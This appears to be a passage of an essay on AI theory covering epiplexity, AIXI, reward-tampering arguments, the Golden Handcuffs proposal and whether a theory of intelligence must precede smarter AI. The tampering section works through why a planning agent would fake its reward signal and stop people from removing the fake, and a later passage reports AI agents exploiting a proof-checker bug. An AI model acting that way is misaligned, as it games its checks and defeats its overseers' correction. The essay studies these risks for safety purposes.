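They also trained transformers on cellular automata, rows of cells that switch on and off according to their own state and their neighbours'. The task was to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Under rule 15, the network quickly learned everything there was to learn. Under rule 30, it made no progress. Under rule 54, it kept improving slowly as it picked up more structure. All three rules take only eight bits to write down, so Kolmogorov complexity barely distinguishes them as training material. Zhang and others had earlier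 found that training on rules of the same class as rule 54 best prepared models for other tasks. These results suggest that people training models on the output of random programs should avoid both trivial output and output that looks like noise.

The order of the data matters too. Finzi and colleagues trained one model on chess games written as the moves followed by the final position, and another on the same games with the final position first. The second order had higher epiplexity, but it was harder to predict, so the loss was higher. After further training, the two models did equally well on chess puzzles, but the second was much better at judging who was ahead. Choosing the order with the lower loss would have produced a worse model for that task.

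A rough estimate of epiplexity is the area between the training loss curve and its final level, so it requires only a record of the loss during training. If the loss falls steadily from 5 bits to 3 bits per symbol over a million symbols, the network has absorbed about a million bits. This shortcut relies on a theorem that can fail under a time limit. It usually gives a figure several times larger than a more rigorous method does, though the two tend to rank data sets similarly. By the rigorous method, ordinary web text had more structure than chess games, and both had more than small images, in which over 99% of the information was random.

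Epiplexity is a promising guide to choosing data, but it measures how much a model learns, not whether what it learns is relevant. A model could learn a lot about chess without getting better at law. The growth proven mathematically is also much slower than the growth seen in experiments. Finzi and colleagues prove that the epiplexity of some data grows with the logarithm of the data's size, but in real data sets it grows much faster.

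### Agents that tamper with their rewards

AIXI is impractical because it plans as well as any agent could, but the same feature makes it useful to safety researchers. A fault in its behaviour can't be due to a lack of intelligence, so a smarter agent with the same goal would have the same fault.

In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined giving AIXI-like agents a "delusion box", a device that can change what an agent observes. They argued that an agent seeking reward would use the box to show itself the highest reward forever. An agent with a fixed goal would also use the box if its observations were the only test of success. So would an agent seeking accurate predictions, since it could make its observations easy to predict. Only an agent seeking knowledge would leave the box alone, because it would learn nothing from observations it had made up.

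Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne extended the argument in 2022. In their example, a machine displays a number that accurately measures how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards as either the number on the display or whatever number the camera reads. Both explanations fit all the evidence until somebody puts a piece of paper with a higher number in front of the camera.

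Trying this is worthwhile for a capable planner. Suppose the two explanations are equally likely, honest work earns 0.6 per step, and 100 steps remain, so honest work would earn 60 in total. If the camera explanation is right, the paper trick earns 1 on every step, or 100 in total. If it is wrong, the agent wastes one step, goes back to work and earns 59.4. Trying the trick therefore earns about 80 on average, which is more than 60, so the agent tries it. If the trick works, the agent also has a reason to stop people from removing the paper.

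The conclusion depends on assumptions that a designer might be able to break. For example, the agent must take both explanations seriously and be able to test them with little effort. The conclusion is a warning about a type of agent and gives no probability that any particular system will become one.

### Replacing the reward

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) accept that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they gave it. They generalise AIXI to an agent that maximises a utility function, a score that its designer assigns to whole histories of actions and observations. For some utility functions, no best policy exists. For example, if an agent can press a button once and scores 1 − 1/t for pressing it at step t, waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever scores 0. They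 prove that a best policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that events in the distant future have little effect on the score.

Another difficulty is that some programs stop printing partway through, and the agent has to decide what such a hypothesis means. In one example, a safe action earns 1, and a risky action earns 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Rewards at each step count half as much as at the step before, starting at one half. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1, while always choosing the risky action is worth only 2/3 if the end of the interaction means death.

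Wyeth and Hutter also consider interpreting the end as a gap in the agent's knowledge and assuming the worst possible rewards there. In this example, the worst possible reward is 1 per step, so always choosing the risky action is worth 4/3. This apparently technical choice of interpretation therefore reverses the agent's decision. They know of no strong reason to prefer the death interpretation, and they describe their analysis as exploratory.

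A utility function gives designers more freedom than a reward signal, but they still have to decide what to put in it. If it scores only the agent's observations, the agent has the same reason to fake them as the goal-seeking agent with the delusion box.

### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) instead proposes making the agent averse to anything new. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a large negative reward, −L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent therefore estimates that a novel plan could gain it little and lose it a lot. If its expected future value falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over.

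Suppose L is 999, and let q be the agent's probability that −L will follow from now on. The expected value is then at most 1 − 1,000q, so a probability of only 0.2% is enough to hand over control.

The universal prior already includes these fears. For any event that has never happened, some program behaves exactly like the familiar world until the event occurs and then gives a reward of −L forever. If the event has a short description, so does this program, and the prior therefore gives it noticeable weight. In Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors, imaginary punishments of this kind kept AIXI from learning. Ebtekar and Cohen use them to restrain the agent. They prove that if L is at least $2^{K+C}$, where C is a constant, the agent will never cause an event that takes K bits to describe unless a mentor has caused it first.

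The agent also learns to do roughly at least as well as its best mentor, because mentors take over at random times to show it other ways of acting. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the share of time mentors are in charge shrinks to zero, but it shrinks slowly. With a discount factor of 0.99, their schedule puts mentors in charge about 70% of the time around the millionth step and about 4% around the trillionth.

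The size of L is a bigger problem. For an event that takes 30 bits to describe, L must be over a billion even without the constant, and a real catastrophe would probably take far more bits to describe. Raising L makes the agent more cautious about everything, because it can't tell good surprises from bad ones. It would avoid a new cure as readily as a new disaster if no mentor could have produced either. Ebtekar and Cohen also point out that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, and that a mentor might be unable to stop it.

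### Do these results apply to trained models?

An obvious objection to all this work is that nobody is building AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter note that developers train leading models mainly to predict the next token, and that reinforcement learning plays a smaller but important role. Rewards during training shape how a model behaves, but the trained model need not act to obtain reward, just as a person who learned good manners through praise can be polite without seeking praise.

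Ebtekar and Cohen reply that large neural networks are biased towards simple explanations and that AIXI is an idealised version of this bias. The evidence for the bias is reasonable, but it concerns prediction and doesn't show that a trained model plans for reward as AIXI does.

The warnings about tampering depend less on the comparison than the safety guarantees do. The paper trick works for any agent that understands where its reward comes from and plans ahead to get more of it, whatever its prior. Reinforcement learning on long tasks could plausibly produce such an agent, so real systems are worth testing for tampering.

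The Golden Handcuffs guarantee requires the prior to give every simple disaster a minimum weight, even if nothing like it has ever happened. A trained network may give an unfamiliar disaster a probability so close to zero that multiplying it by L makes no difference, and the mentor would then never take over. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest adapting existing machine learning methods, and they cite researchers who trained neural networks to be pessimistic for another purpose. They leave it to experiments to test whether an agent can be cautious enough to be safe and still be useful.

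## Must a scientific theory of intelligence come before smarter AI?

Engineers have already made AI much smarter without a scientific theory of intelligence, so progress does not generally require one. Today's methods may still reach a point where further progress requires new theory, and developers may need a theory to keep very capable systems safe even if they can build them without one. AI systems may end up doing much of the theoretical work themselves.

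### Allen and Greaves's argument

*The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves, disputed the futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction that machines would overtake human intelligence by about 2045. Kurzweil based his prediction largely on the exponential growth of computing power. Allen and Greaves objected that faster computers would only run existing software faster. They wrote that smarter software requires "a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition", and that researchers had barely begun to acquire it. A blog post, *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), reproduces passages from both sides.

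The argument is stronger if it covers any kind of intelligence, not only the human kind:

1. Machines will become much more intelligent only if somebody creates smarter software.
2. Nobody can create that software without first understanding, scientifically, how intelligence works.
3. Such understanding comes slowly.
4. Machine intelligence will therefore rise slowly.

Allen and Greaves supported the third premise with the "complexity brake", the idea that the more scientists learn about the brain, the more complicated the next level turns out to be. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* also reports their claim that discoveries about the brain arrive irregularly and show no sign of speeding up exponentially.

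They also considered two ways around a full science of the brain. One is to copy a brain from a detailed scan, but a working copy also requires knowing how each part behaves. The other is to build something equivalent from scratch, but they thought AI research was far from doing so and unlikely to improve fast. AI Impacts judged the claims about speed to be the controversial part and thought the article gave too little evidence to settle them.

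Kurzweil replied that the brain's design has to fit in the genome, which he estimated holds tens of millions of bytes of design information. The brain has around 100 trillion connections, so most of them must repeat a much smaller number of patterns. This limits how much design there is to discover, but discovering it could still be hard. The cellular automaton rule 30 can be written in eight bits, yet Finzi and colleagues' network could not learn to predict it.

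His better reply was that much of AI had already advanced without significant insight into how the brain does similar things. Lincoln Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, went further and argued that no understanding was necessary, because scanning lets people simulate systems they don't understand. Brain scans played little part in later AI progress, but both writers disputed the second premise, which turned out to be the weak one.

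### Deutsch's argument

The physicist David Deutsch defended a more philosophical version in his 2012 essay *Creative blocks*. He believes general AI must be possible, because a universal computer can simulate any physical process, including a brain. The difficulty, in his view, is specifying what the program should do. A programmer can describe a chess program by its results, which are legal moves that tend to win. But Deutsch argues that what distinguishes human brains "cannot be specified" in this way. People create explanations nobody had before, so a programmer can't list the correct outputs in advance.

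Deutsch concluded that general AI would require a philosophical breakthrough about how minds create knowledge. He thought more computing power would not help until then, and compared hoping otherwise to expecting skyscrapers to fly if people build them tall enough. In the text published by the Oxford Martin School (2012), he wrote that nobody was better at programming a general AI than Alan Turing would have been.

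Deutsch also rejects the idea that minds work by induction, the process that Solomonoff's theory idealises. He recalled that the year began with 19 in all of the thousands of dates he had seen, yet he fully expected the year after 1999 to begin with 20. This is a good objection to a predictor that only counts repetitions, but it is less effective against Solomonoff's, because a short program that counts upwards accounts for all the old dates and predicts the new one. However, Solomonoff's predictor finds that program by trying every possible program, and the theory doesn't explain how a person finds a good explanation without doing this.

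### What universal intelligence theory shows about the argument

Researchers have had an exact mathematical definition of an ideal agent since 2000, but it did not lead them to capable systems. People who made little use of the definition later built such systems. Concluding from this history that theory doesn't help requires a different argument from concluding that nobody needs it.

AIXI's failure to produce capable systems is weak evidence against Allen and Greaves's claim that we must understand intelligence before we can build smarter AI, because that claim is compatible with some theories being useless. A defender can add that AIXI was the wrong kind of theory. Allen and Greaves wanted to know how cognition works, and Deutsch wanted to know how minds create explanations, but AIXI defines the best possible behaviour without specifying how any real machine could produce it. The failure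 is stronger evidence against Hutter's hope that a definition of intelligence would leave only computational problems to solve.

This defence is reasonable, but anyone who uses it should say in advance what the right kind of theory would look like. Otherwise, whenever a theory fails to produce intelligent machines, they can say it was the wrong kind.

The success of deep learning is a much bigger problem for the argument, because the second premise says that nobody can create smarter software without prior understanding. The premise seems plausible if a programmer has to write the intelligent behaviour line by line, but in deep learning, training finds billions of weights that no person chose. Engineers need to recognise better performance, which is usually far easier than explaining it. Natural selection also produced human brains without a theory, although it took an enormously long time.

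Engineers knew calculus and probability, and they learned from measurements such as scaling laws. Defenders might count this as prior scientific understanding, but much of it wasn't prior, since engineers acquired it by building systems and seeing what happened. It was also mostly about training networks, and they learned little from it about the foundations of human cognition.

Success so far doesn't show that the next steps will be possible without theory, but the same is true of any technology that is still improving. Those who think theory must come first need a specific reason to expect that trial and error will stop working.

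### Will today's methods run out?

Genewein and colleagues distinguish two ways today's methods might change. Developers may keep adding components, such as better memory or the ability to go on learning after training, or they may have to replace the basic approach of training large networks on data collected beforehand. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether replacement will be necessary, but they list several problems that might force it, such as models stating falsehoods confidently or obeying instructions hidden in the text they read. All of these problems have become less severe as developers extended the existing approach, but it is unclear whether that will continue.

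Kurzweil and Allen had a similar disagreement. Allen and Greaves warned that extrapolated trends "work until they don't". Kurzweil replied that when engineers in the 1950s could no longer shrink vacuum tubes, the pressure to find a replacement grew, and computing kept improving. That example shows that a field can keep advancing after one of its methods reaches its limit, but it doesn't guarantee that a replacement for large neural networks will be ready in time.

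Deutsch's worry has also returned in a more testable form. Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, suggests that AI systems may face an "abstraction barrier" because they learn from concepts that people have already formed. Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only pre-Newtonian science. They think it highly improbable that such a model could reach general relativity without ideas such as calculus and universal gravitation. In 2025, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a related test of whether an AI could discover general relativity from what Einstein had to work with. He said that the systems of the time could not.

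If the barrier is real, an AI would have to test new scientific concepts against the physical world, and progress would slow to the speed of experiments. This would limit how fast AI can improve, but it wouldn't be evidence that people need a theory of intelligence first. A system might learn to form new concepts by interacting with the world, and its builders might understand that process no better than they understand current training.

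The complexity brake can be measured too. Nicholas Bloom and others estimated in 2020 that keeping up the usual rate of improvement in computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. If AI research follows the same pattern, each further advance will take more effort. Genewein and colleagues accept this, but point out that artificial researchers could multiply much faster than human ones. If effective computing power grows tenfold a year, the same budget pays for 18 times as many of them after about 15 months. They would still have to wait for large training runs and physical experiments, so their output would probably grow less than their numbers.

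### Self-improvement requires an independent test

Zenil and colleagues give a reason why AI might fail to improve itself. Suppose a model writes a large amount of text, and its successor trains on that text to minimise log loss. An exact copy of the old model would have the lowest possible loss, so perfect training would only reproduce the old model.

Imperfect training changes the model but does not favor improvements. In a simple version of the process, each generation copies the frequencies in N samples from the one before. The chance that two random outputs differ then shrinks by an average of 1/N of its value per generation. With 1,000 samples, it halves in about 690 generations.

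Outside data can prevent this even if its share keeps falling, as long as the share falls slowly enough. Suppose outside data makes up 1/2 of the first update, 1/3 of the second, 1/4 of the third and so on. After 99 updates, a hundredth of the original error remains. If the shares are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, more than half the error remains no matter how many updates follow.

Zenil and colleagues ran an experiment with 48 hidden patterns. A program saw the first eight bits of each pattern, then updated its guess 14 times. When it treated its own predictions as evidence, it got only 54% of later bits right and identified one pattern. When it received a randomly chosen true bit each time, it got 99% right and identified 42. When it requested the true value of the bit it was least sure of, it identified all 48. In all three cases, its guesses agreed perfectly with the evidence it had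 accepted, so this agreement did not show whether it was making progress.

The program's list of candidate patterns already included the right ones, and the version that trained on itself received no new facts, so the result was almost inevitable. It illustrates the argument more than it tests it, but the argument is sound.

The argument made by Zenil and colleagues, however, calls for an independent test, which is much less than a theory of intelligence. The test could be the rules of chess, a proof checker, a laboratory experiment, or a stopwatch for a program that is supposed to run faster. They also think a self-improving system must build explicit models, such as programs or equations, whose consequences it can check. They accept that a neural network could learn to do this. They say a system would refute their view if it kept making verified discoveries across changing fields while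 merely imitating its own outputs, with no such models or tests.

Theory becomes more important when better tests are needed. A chess score can measure improvement at chess, but self-improvement towards general superintelligence needs some way to tell whether a change has made the system more capable overall. The universal intelligence measure defines such a score, but nobody can calculate it. Genewein and colleagues say that designing a practical test of general intelligence beyond the human level is an unsolved problem. They mention SuperARC, which generates tasks at different levels of Kolmogorov complexity, as one possible way to build tests that stay useful once systems surpass people. If that works, the theory would help people measure progress even though it didn't produce the systems being measured.

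### Does safety need a theory first?

Builders can usually learn what a system can do by trying it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that safety is different, because people may have no chance to correct a mistake made by a system much smarter than they are.

Eliezer Yudkowsky explained the need for theory in a 2018 dialogue, *The Rocket Alignment Problem*. In it, people build increasingly powerful craft and assume they will be able to point one at the Moon. Meanwhile, a mathematician is trying to work out how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth forever. If the builders can't solve this simplified problem, they don't understand motion in space well enough to aim a real rocket.

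Nate Soares, another MIRI researcher, made a similar argument in *MIRI's Approach* in 2015. He argued that even with a computer the size of Jupiter, nobody knows how to write a program that would reliably pursue a goal as simple as making as much diamond as possible. AIXI doesn't solve the problem, because it might tamper with its reward signal instead of making diamonds. MIRI valued ideals with unlimited computing power because they could expose gaps like this one.

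Allen and Greaves predicted that builders would be unable to go ahead without a theory, whereas MIRI worries because they can. MIRI's argument is about what people ought to do first, so the success of deep learning doesn't refute it. If anything, that success made the problem more urgent, because capability grew faster than understanding. In early 2024 MIRI announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication over technical research, because it had become pessimistic that anyone would solve the technical problem in time.

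The history of steam boilers is a partial objection to MIRI's argument. Early boilers exploded and killed people, and engineers made them safer through inspection and better construction, much of it before they had a mature theory of heat. But other engineers survived each explosion and could learn from it. Testing and gradual correction may also be enough for advanced AI if it fails in small ways first and people recognise those failures as warnings. If the first serious failure could be irreversible, builders need some other reason to trust the system, and the most obvious candidate is a theory that explains its behaviour.

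Researchers have described idealised agents that cooperate with being switched off or are indifferent to it. Genewein and colleagues note that nobody has yet turned these theoretical results into practical guarantees for leading AI systems.

### Could AI supply the theory?

Allen and Greaves assumed that people would do the science. By late 2026, AI was solving mathematical research problems on a large scale. Live Science reported in September that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved the forced Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. In October, according to Retraction Watch, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with solutions to or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

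AI is also doing a growing share of AI research. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. With AI's share growing this quickly, the slow pace of human science is a poor guide to how soon new theory might arrive.

It is less clear that AI will produce a good theory of intelligence. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended tasks. Developing a theory of intelligence involves both kinds of task. A proof checker can confirm a theorem about learning, and a training run can show whether a formula predicted the right scaling exponent, but neither can establish whether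 a definition of intelligence captures what people care about.

For example, a proof checker would have accepted Hutter's proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is Pareto optimal. An AI might also have found the later proof if somebody had asked the right question, but the open-ended part was suspecting that the first theorem, though correct, might not distinguish AIXI from other policies.

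Even automatic checking can fail. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents at a simulated conference tried to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they could not stop the others. People who rely on AI for a theory of intelligence will need to check that it proved the statement they asked for.

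Much AI research doesn't need a theory. An automated researcher can change a training method, measure the result and keep the change if it helps, just as human engineers have done. It is easier to check that a method works than to check an explanation of why, so automation may speed up capability more than understanding. Developers who want theory to come first for safety's sake would then have to assign AI systems to work on theory and wait for the results before training the next model.
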